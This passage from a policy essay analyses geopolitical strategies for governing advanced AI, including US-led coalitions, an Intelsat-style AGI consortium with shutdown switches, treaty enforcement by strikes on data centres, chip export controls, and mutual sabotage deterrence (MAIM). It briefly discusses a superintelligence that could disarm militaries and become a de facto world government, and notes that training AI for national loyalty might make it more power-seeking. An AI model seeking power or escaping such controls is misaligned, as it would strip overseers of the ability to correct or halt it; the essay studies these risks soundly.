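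The finding about monopolies deserves more attention than the overall estimate of war. The nuclear record is consistent with it, since Israel and the United States already had the bomb when they attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when its own monopoly was at stake. A state that already has far better AI would have the best intelligence, the least fear of retaliation and the most to lose if others caught up. It could also say its attack was enforcing a safety rule.

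## Arrangements led or imposed by the United States

Some people who want limits on dangerous AI think the United States should first get well ahead in AI, then use that lead to set the rules. It would not need Russia's or China's agreement to start, so it could avoid the arguments that stalled the Baruch Plan. It might also end up with a monopoly on advanced AI, and RAND researchers think a state could attack others to keep such a monopoly.

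### The case for leading first

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the US government should run a superintelligence project with its closest democratic allies and use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States, backed by its military power, offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. He doubts that a treaty could hold while the race is close, because a country that cheated a little might win outright.

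Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed.

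Amodei's 2026 essays combine the case for racing with calls for caution. According to Semafor's summary, the January essay urges democracies to outpace autocracies, partly through export controls on chips, while taking care to avoid catastrophe. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September) calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. That cooperation would have to include China, which the 2024 plan treated as an adversary.

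The plan to lead first works only if four things are true. The United States must be ahead and stay ahead. Its lead must give it something to threaten or bargain with. A coalition of a few countries must be able to act faster than the whole world could. The countries left out must prefer the coalition's terms to resisting.

### What a coalition project might look like

The most detailed version comes from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an international company modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The company would aim to build AGI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and later superintelligence.

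The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join. China could join later as an ordinary member. Members would ban all frontier training outside the project.

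| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Reserve for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Votes would follow shares, although only countries could vote, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major questions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block the United States. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but every founder's leaders would have access to a switch that could shut the centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, so that no single government could take it.

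Forethought calls this a tentative best guess that is almost certainly wrong in its details, and concedes that the small membership is unjust to most of the world's population. It accepts American control of most decisions because it thinks the US government would refuse anything less.

### The view from Beijing and Moscow

The United States leads by only around six months, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Forethought's proposal is to enlarge this lead by paying for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, ten times more computation is equivalent to about two years of progress in algorithms. The coalition's lead could then grow from months to years, enough time to slow down and make the system safe.

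China would see a single Western AGI project as a sudden attempt to gain a lead that China could not close. It would have time to respond, because a training run that might cost trillions of dollars is hard to hide. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that China might merge its own projects in reply, and might do so faster and more efficiently than the West. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which would be an advantage if power becomes the main limit on data centres. It might also try harder to steal the Western model, or blockade Taiwan to slow the project down.

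A lead in AI gives Washington leverage over countries that need American technology, but some of that leverage depends on its allies. Forethought suggests that the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines from the United States, or to supply China, unless Washington shared control. An American president who pushed these countries too hard could lose the chip embargo on China.

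Moscow has less to lose than Beijing from exclusion. Western sanctions have already cut Russia off from much advanced technology, and it has little frontier AI to protect, so a ban on AI trade would do it only modest further harm. It also has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied threats that states have made since 1918 to force others to give something up, and found that nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than others. If that also holds for AI, a large lead might protect the United States well without enabling it to compel Russia to do anything.

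Small groups usually agree faster. The eleven founders of Intelsat agreed on interim rules in 1964, but the permanent rules took effect only in 1973. Yet even three close allies negotiating over one narrow subject can take longer to agree than the length of the present American lead in AI. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands brought comparable rules into force in July and September 2023.

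Most countries would probably accept the coalition's terms, since they have no frontier laboratories to give up and would want access to the technology. A country that stayed outside but stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing". It would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a commitment that the coalition would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused to stop would lose all AI-related trade. Russia might find good standing attractive because it would have to give up little. China would have to close the most advanced part of its AI industry in return for access that the coalition could later cut off.

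Full membership would give China little control. If it bought every share on sale, it would hold 23 per cent, and its portion of the reserve would add about 0.9 per cent. The United States and the other founders would hold 67 per cent, just above the two-thirds needed to settle major questions, so they could outvote the rest of the world combined even on those.

The precedents for joining later are mixed. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, the American-led satellite consortium, set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, and joined only as it was collapsing in 1991. China joined in 1977. But neither country's survival depended on who ran the satellites. Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because Moscow helped to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its own bombs. The treaty was a bargain between two superpowers to limit other countries' weapons,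 so it is closer to MIRI's draft agreement than to an American-led coalition.

### When the first project becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why excluded countries might fear the project. Someone must decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AI then improves itself very quickly, the board could soon control a superintelligence able to disarm other militaries and stop anyone else from building their own. The board would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. Forethought treats this as one possibility among several, and considers it more likely the faster and more concentrated AI progress is.

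It concludes, with little confidence, that such a project should at least belong to several governments, so that one can resist if another turns authoritarian. The project's voting shares should be fixed, because otherwise a country could gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Its rules should also be temporary, and the draft treaty for the Intelsat-style project would replace them within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

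Forethought would still exclude authoritarian governments from the coalition. It argues that moving from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented is an improvement of eight orders of magnitude, whereas moving from there to the whole world adds much less. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

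The arithmetic may be a reasonable guide to the danger of dictatorship, but it leaves out the danger of war. China's 1.4 billion people add little to the sum, but their government has nuclear weapons. Forethought accepts that the prospect of world government makes drastic action by outsiders more likely, including theft of the model, shortcuts on safety and military strikes on the project. It recommends giving outsiders major benefits from AGI and credible reassurance that nobody will violate their sovereignty afterwards, but it is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power.

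These recommendations address some fears better than others. A share of the profits would help a country that fears being left poor but do little for a government that fears being overthrown. Such a government would want a veto, a shutdown switch or its own copy of the AI. In the Intelsat design, only founders get any of these. Outsiders would have to rely on a promise from the coalition, and Patell and Guest's objection to such promises applies to a group of states as well as to a single state.

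Forethought's researchers also differ about whether to merge projects at all. The 2024 note's uncertain best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. The 2026 proposal tentatively argues that an international project would be better than the realistic alternatives, including one run by the United States alone. The case for an international project depends heavily on whether the other founders' switches and vetoes would still work after AGI exists. The United States would have a strong motive to get round them, and half the data centres would be on its soil.

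### Enforcement against those who refuse

Forethought would cut off trade with countries that keep training frontier models, but a country that is willing to lose the trade could carry on. MIRI's draft treaty goes further. Scher and colleagues set out who could act, against whom and how:

| Measure | Who decides | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Members | Mainly non-members |
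| Demand for an explanation within five days | Any member | Another member |
| Inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours | The United States and China together | A member, at most 20 times a year |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, call for sanctions | The United States and China together | A member in breach |
| Trade and asset restrictions, visa bans, appeal to the Security Council | Any member | Anyone |
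| Sabotage, seizure of chips, military attack | Any member | Anyone |

Members would have to try sanctions and diplomacy before attacking, except in an emergency. The attacker would need credible evidence that the target was building superintelligence or was about to start. Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. The attacker could not take territory or change the target's government, and would have to state publicly what would make it stop.

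Inspecting a suspected site requires the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, but any member can decide alone to bomb it. Members can act alone because no treaty could stop a great power from defending itself, and waiting for a vote might be fatal. The rule also lets a member that cannot get an inspection legally attack the site instead. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but because its decisions need consensus, the United States or China could probably block any finding against itself.

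Members would also promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but non-members could regard one as the start of a war. The draft describes these attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, which many governments would dispute if the target had neither attacked anyone nor signed the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet worm and the June 2025 airstrikes used against it, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

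All this assumes that China helps with enforcement. Scher and colleagues rely on the combined influence of the two leading AI powers to draw in other countries. An American-led coalition that copied the enforcement rules without China would have a much harder task. Its main target would be China, the country best able to resist, and excluding China would give Russia and others a reason to resist as well.

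### Russell's ultimatum

The idea of using a temporary monopoly to force a permanent settlement dates from the first atomic bombs. In October 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to join an international government, even at the risk of war. He was fairly sure that Moscow would give way. For a time he denied having supported a preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview, when he was a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, he agreed that he had. He said he had wanted great pressure on Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan and had thought war might be necessary if it kept refusing.

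Russell thought the alternative was worse, because if things drifted, the Soviet Union would build a large stock of atomic bombs and a nuclear war would follow. Around 1950 he forecast that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government, none of which had happened by 2000.

An ultimatum might well have failed. In June 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Stalin blockaded West Berlin. In 1949, American planners doubted that even bombing 70 cities would force a Soviet surrender. If an ultimatum had failed, the United States would have had to fight such a war or back down.

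In 2026 some writers on AI revived Russell's argument. They think hostile powers with ever better AI cannot balance each other forever, so one country or coalition will eventually gain military dominance, by treaty or by war. Some of them find this alarming but hope the winner would then pause AI development, since it would have no one left to race against. Critics object that Russell was just as sure that the balance of his time would not last.

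The defenders reply that Russell expected military technology to keep advancing rapidly, whereas nobody in the following half-century built a reliable defence against nuclear missiles. They expect AI to bring back rapid advances. This explains only part of his mistake, because he expected war as soon as the Soviet arsenal was large, even without further inventions. Hydrogen bombs then made the weapons up to a thousand times more powerful, but the balance held, partly because both sides came to see nuclear war as unwinnable and partly because they agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

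His forecast also determined his policy. An ultimatum with a 10 per cent chance of causing a war was the safer choice if waiting had a 90 per cent chance of causing an equally bad one, but reckless if waiting had only a 5 per cent chance. Anyone who is nearly certain that an uncontrolled AI race ends in disaster will also be drawn to an ultimatum, and will make a grave mistake if that certainty is misplaced. An AI ultimatum would also be more dangerous than Russell's, because this time the country receiving it would already have nuclear weapons.

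### Do states gang up on the strongest?

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them. If that prediction were reliable, an American-led checkpoint would almost automatically produce a rival coalition. William Wohlforth and eight co-authors tested the theory in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), using eight case studies that cover more than 2,000 years, mostly outside modern Europe. The cases include the Assyrian empire, the rise of Rome and the wars that unified ancient China.

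They found no general tendency towards a balance of power. States threatened by a rising empire often left the fighting to others, copied its military methods too slowly or disagreed about who the main threat was. Dominance by one state was common. Whether it lasted depended a good deal on whether the empire could govern what it conquered and whether new states entered the system from outside.

Europe's history is different, but it is also somewhat reassuring for the United States. Jack Levy and William Thompson reported in 2010 that, over five centuries, the great powers often allied against a state that dominated on land but seldom against the leading sea power. A distant naval power could not easily invade them. This may help explain why no major alliance formed against the United States after 1991.

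An anti-American coalition is far from certain. US allies might well stay loyal, and poorer countries might take the benefits. But weaker states that fail to unite against a stronger one do not necessarily accept their position or do well under it. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one by one, the last in 221 BC. Leaders in Beijing know this history well, and could conclude from it that they should resist early.

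Nuclear weapons also make allies less necessary. A state can build more warheads instead of recruiting partners, and China is doing so. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 in early 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China and Russia have also grown closer without promising to fight for each other. In May 2025 they jointly condemned President Trump's planned missile shield, the Golden Dome, as destabilising. An AI lead that seemed to threaten their arsenals would give them much more reason to cooperate, since both need their missiles to get past American defences.

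The comparison with sea powers may not hold for AI. A navy cannot occupy a large country, but a superintelligence that can disable weapons and factories at a distance might not need to occupy one to control it. If the first AGI project could become a world government, other states would have as much reason to fear it as Europeans had to fear Napoleon's armies.

### What the chip controls have bought

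Since October 2022 the United States has tried to use its position in the chip supply chain to hold back Chinese AI. This is the closest any state has come so far to imposing a limit on another state's AI.

The controls have substantially limited China's compute. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Yet DeepSeek released R1 a few months later, and the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones, though nobody knows how close they would be without the controls.

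Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. The Biden administration wrote a rule to limit this access, but the Trump administration said in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and did not replace it until 16 November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

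The new rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies with data centres there. Foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms have 90 days to get a licence or face export restrictions. Systems that online retailers and social media companies use are exempt. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, expects the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting any single company would. Enforcing a checkpoint on an unwilling great power involves policing data centres in countries that have no part in the dispute, as Washington must now do under this rule.

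China has responded partly by learning to do without American chips. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China a weakened chip in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, although it was better than much of what they could get at home. Every Chinese factory that replaces a foreign supplier reduces what the next American restriction can achieve. The United States may therefore gradually lose its leverage from chips, as it lost its atomic monopoly.

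China has also used export controls as leverage. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips, in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, weapons and other products. Within weeks the two governments agreed a truce, under which China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

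The rule of November 2026 put that truce at risk. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the truce on rare earths expires on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*. The suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium was also due to end, either in late November 2026 (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*) or in November 2027 (Tom's Hardware). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new chip curbs as one of the main tests of the two countries' improved relations.

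Beijing held back at first. Xi Jinping welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen two days after the announcement, and in its account of their talks China promised more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China badly needs to stop the spiral of export controls and should not reimpose its own on rare earths. This suggests that the controls hurt China and that Beijing might make concessions to end them.

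The United States has not made clear what it would accept in return. In 2025 it let Nvidia sell some restricted chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue, and it eased other restrictions to obtain rare earths. Neither bargain limited what Chinese laboratories could build. American officials also disagree with one another. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, while the Commerce Department had declined to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Trump described the dispute as one between officials who want to be friendly with China and others who want a "blowup", and AsiaOne quotes him as calling both views acceptable.

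If Beijing concludes that the chip export controls will stay whatever it does, it has no reason to offer limits on AI in exchange for lifting them. To use the controls as leverage for a checkpoint, Washington would have to say which limits it wants and be ready to sell the chips if China accepted them. That is hard for a government that also wants to keep its lead, because the chips could help China catch up.

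## Mutual threats of sabotage as a substitute for a checkpoint

Great powers that will not accept a common authority could still try to restrain one another with threats. Each would warn its rivals that it will disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and each would hold back because its own projects are just as vulnerable. Under this arrangement, no state would have to sign a charter or give a foreign official a veto.

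In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published a paper based on this idea, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

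### The proposal

If an American laboratory came close to superintelligence, China would have a reason to stop the project whether or not the laboratory could control the system. The United States could use a system it controlled to dominate China, and losing control would be a catastrophe for everyone, including China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that China would not wait to find out which would happen.

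*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a rival state would also have the means to sabotage a frontier AI project. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

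The response would escalate in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities that reach well beyond AI. A target could back down at any step. Under the proposal, states would also explain in advance which projects would alarm them, build data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them, and work towards inspections.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, predicts that threats of mutual sabotage will become the default as nations realize they are possible, and argues that Washington must prepare. Barnett and Scher also think such a regime may be the default. They say it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could sabotage it, and that governments could deliberately improve both abilities.

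### Acting before rather than after

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to act before a rival develops a dangerous capability, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on threats to retaliate after an attack. MAIM works only if each side can launch a successful first strike on the other's AI, so each must leave its most valuable technology exposed. Mazarr says this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch such a strike.

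Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they call pre-emption, though it was preventive in the sense used here. They also set a more modest goal for MAIM than MAD had to meet. It only has to hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They find that AI lacks four of them: a clear line, visible attacks, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. The other three are in doubt, because it is unclear whether the means to retaliate would survive, whether a strike would succeed, and whether owners can keep control of the technology itself.

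Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if the saboteur stays anonymous. They have a point, but they also want early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack does this poorly, because a laboratory whose training run fails for unexplained reasons may blame its own engineers and start again.

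### Where the line would be

A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but AI research changes by degrees. In what strategists call salami slicing, a laboratory could hand over a tenth of its work to AI systems, then half, then nearly all, without ever giving a rival an obvious moment to act.

Hendrycks proposes to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. He and Khoja add that a line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test what counts as sufficient. Delaney, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. NATO has not said exactly what would make it shoot one down, but Russia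 is still more careful than it would be if NATO never fired.

In both examples, the victim notices the act. A country knows when its power grid fails or a foreign jet enters its airspace, but nobody abroad feels any effect when a laboratory's last human researcher stops making decisions. Vague red lines probably deter large, visible steps much better than small ones inside a laboratory.

The red line for sabotage may also come too late. David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that once AI systems can do research on their own, very little separates ordinary software work from a decisive strategic advantage. A government also cannot forbid only the dangerous skills, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add considerably to its abilities after training.

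Abecassis would have states threaten sabotage much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute needed for frontier training, which foreign governments could monitor more easily. But this threat would stop most advanced AI development, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to stop only bids for dominance. States would also have to threaten sabotage over activity that almost everyone now regards as legitimate business.

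### Seeing the danger in time

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments would watch the wrong signs of progress. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, designs and ways of using data. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Research spread across a dozen or more laboratories would strain any intelligence service, and China's closed system makes its laboratories harder to spy on than America's.

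A government could therefore miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines Washington noticing that China is stockpiling chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service.

False alarms would be common if real breakthroughs are rare. As an invented example, suppose that at any given review there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is close to a breakthrough. Spies correctly report nine real breakthroughs out of ten, and wrongly report one in 10 per cent of the other reviews. The chance that an alarm is real is then

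0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1)

or about 32 per cent. A government that attacked after every alarm would be attacking a harmless project two times out of three.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat works only if the state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it cannot tell without inspections. To break the circle, the state might have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, which most governments would treat as blackmail. In the meantime it would rely on spies, and the rival could not easily tell whether they were there to check on its work or to steal it.

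Rapid AI progress makes all this harder. Abecassis and Arnold both worry about an AI that improves itself within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursive self-improvement to superintelligence at months to years. Even a few months is short for a step-by-step strategy, since the attacker must act, assess the damage, talk to the other side and decide whether to go further.

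Arnold also describes how fear of an attack could lead to one. Each side knows that seeming close to superintelligence will provoke the other to attack, so a side that is close, or looks close, is tempted to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. Governments would have reason to fear a rival's progress either way, but a promise to attack makes a mistake more damaging. A government that has made no threat can wait when a report is doubtful, while one that has promised to act loses credibility by waiting.

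### Exposed laboratories

A country that expected sabotage could move its training underground or spread it over many sites, which better methods of distributed training would make easier. Hendrycks and Khoja think these defences would take enough time and money to slow the project even if nobody attacked it. If a state fortified its data centres while refusing inspections and talks, its rivals would also learn something about its intentions.

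But companies have ordinary reasons to protect their data centres. After Iran bombed Amazon's in the Gulf in March 2026, any operator in the region had good reason to fortify, even with no interest in world domination. RAND researchers recommend more protection for the United States as a whole. Mazarr wants Washington to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure and to promise not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, without restricting the pace of progress. If the United States took this advice while China followed the logic of MAIM, Beijing could mistake American caution for preparation to race.

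Among the steps a supporter of MAIM might favour, Delaney lists not building the strongest class of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But weak security also helps criminals and smaller states steal dangerous models, and keeping such models out of terrorists' hands is another main goal of *Superintelligence Strategy*. A defender of the paper, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counted a rival's theft of a model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft between two great powers might do that, but it is much harder to see how anyone could keep a laboratory open to Chinese or American spies and closed to everyone else.

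### Could the threats start a war?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a rival's own fear of escalation could deter it from sabotage. The 2018 review of American nuclear policy said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If Washington expected this, it would continue developing AI despite the threat of sabotage.

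If Washington did take the threats seriously, the result might be worse. RAND published Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* on 13 March 2025, about a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. They thought each side would study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, and they feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive.

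Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance, not the state that threatens to stop it, which is defending itself. They expect people to come to accept this view, since the idea of keeping the peace through the threat of mutual destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Their best argument is that a race would give states reasons to attack even without a written doctrine. *Against racing to AGI* similarly concludes that the risk of escalation rises under both a deterrence regime and an open race. The disagreement is then about whether announcing the threats makes an attack less likely. Announcing them should help if the main danger is that leaders misjudge what their rivals will tolerate, but do harm if it is that they misread what their rivals are doing.

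The key decision-makers also have to know about the threat and believe it. A company racing ahead while its government pays little attention, or a general who has never heard of MAIM, could upset the balance. More than two countries are involved, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that one with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

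### What a delay is worth

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined country. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. An attack on hardware would probably affect only part of it before the owners noticed. In the AI war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, but both continued development at a slower pace. He has not yet seen even open strikes halt development in a game, though he concedes the sample is small.

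Rehman and colleagues add that a country which gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. So it may as well carry on and hope it isn't attacked.

A simple calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a bid for superintelligence is worth V if it succeeds and costs K if sabotage defeats it, and holding back is worth R. If s is the chance that sabotage works, the threat deters the bid when

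s > (V − R) / (V + K)

With V set at 10:

| What holding back is worth (R) | What a defeated bid costs (K) | Chance of success that sabotage needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, the loss of the project | 91% |
| 0 | 5, the project and wider punishment | 67% |
| 5 | 1, the loss of the project | 45% |
| 5 | 5, the project and wider punishment | 33% |

In the first row, the country expects nothing from restraint, and only near-certain sabotage would stop it. Adding punishment beyond the project lowers the probability of sabotage needed to deter the country. Abecassis expects that MAIM would come to rely on such punishment, which he considers far more dangerous than sabotage aimed at the project alone. Raising R, the country's expected benefit from restraint, works better in this example and requires no attack. A country that expects half the benefits of slower, shared development has much less reason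 to gamble.

Deterrence also depends on the size of the prize. If V were 100 while R stayed at 5 and K at 1, sabotage would need a 94 per cent chance of success to deter. Some critics argue that no uncertain threat can deter a state that sees superintelligence as an unlimited prize. But a state that takes the risk of losing control seriously would not see it that way, and if the two sides expected to share the prize, the value of restraint would rise with it.

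Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a state that could not be deterred, because the threats would force it to spend on defence, push it towards less risky methods, and show everyone else what it was doing. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that a delay could give researchers more time to make AI safe. It also warns, as the other critics mostly do not, that states trying to keep up while policing their rivals would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side. Training for such loyalty might make the systems more inclined to seek power.

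### How likely it is

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25 per cent.

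The American lead over China is also estimated at about six months, so a delay that barely met his test could erase it.

The figures are one person's guesses, and the claims affect each other. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected Washington to fight back. Delaney also separates whether this will happen from whether anyone should want it. Someone who fears a careless American superintelligence more than a limited conflict might welcome the threats, and would then want data centres in remote places where an attack would kill few people. Someone who fears nuclear war or Chinese influence more might prefer hardened data centres and a promise of severe retaliation. Both should want research on verification and on keeping AI under control.

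### A road to a checkpoint or a replacement for one

MAIM would have some of the effect of a single checkpoint without a central authority, because each great power could block a rival's project by force, without a vote. In 1946 Baruch wanted to take away the great powers' veto, whereas MAIM would give every capable state a veto over everybody else's AI. It also avoids a weakness of American-led plans, because no state would be exempt from the others' threats.

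Mutual threats of sabotage would cover much less than a checkpoint. Great powers would threaten projects that could upset the balance between them, but they might ignore a smaller project that risked a catastrophe for other reasons. Equal AI capabilities would not end the competition either. A state could still gain by handing more of its economy and armed forces to AI than its rival dared to, and limits on research would not prevent this.

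Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as an "organic pathway" to agreement. States will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and the prospect of mutual sabotage gives them one. Once states can monitor each other and halt each other's projects, they have most of what an enforceable agreement needs. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better hardware and algorithms are likely to make any deterrence regime temporary, which is a reason not to rely on threats alone.

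Threats of force have led both towards and away from agreement. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their capitals and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 2013 an American threat to bomb Syria led to a deal under which inspectors removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, although Syria later used such weapons again. Attacks seem to have worked less well than threats. Iraq pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and Iran stopped allowing some inspections after its nuclear sites were attacked. If AI followed a similar pattern, threats of sabotage might lead to inspections, but carrying them out might end those inspections.

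Mutual threats of sabotage do not remove the commitment problem. A state's power to sabotage its rival would depend on AI. If one side's cyber defences improved much faster, the other's threat would weaken, and so would any agreement based on it. The weaker side would see this coming and might want to carry out its threat while it still could.

### Pooling compute while keeping the means to halt it

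The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, proposed in 2026, combines MAIM with a central authority. A new International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier compute into a few secure sites and supervise all AI research above a set threshold. It would begin with strong executive powers modelled on those of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under one authority a few years after the Second World War. It could use advanced AI only for narrow purposes, such as making AI safe and building defences. Member states would later get back more control over computing.

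The authority would punish violations by cutting off access, first to the best models, then to all advanced ones, and finally to compute in general. States would keep two checks on it. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off the pooled data centres. In an extreme case, a single state could also attack them, which is why they would be built far from cities.

Under this design, no single government could veto action against a dangerous project the way Russia and China can in the Security Council. Members could also stop the authority if it were captured. Forethought's Intelsat-style company would have similar switches, but only its founders would hold them.

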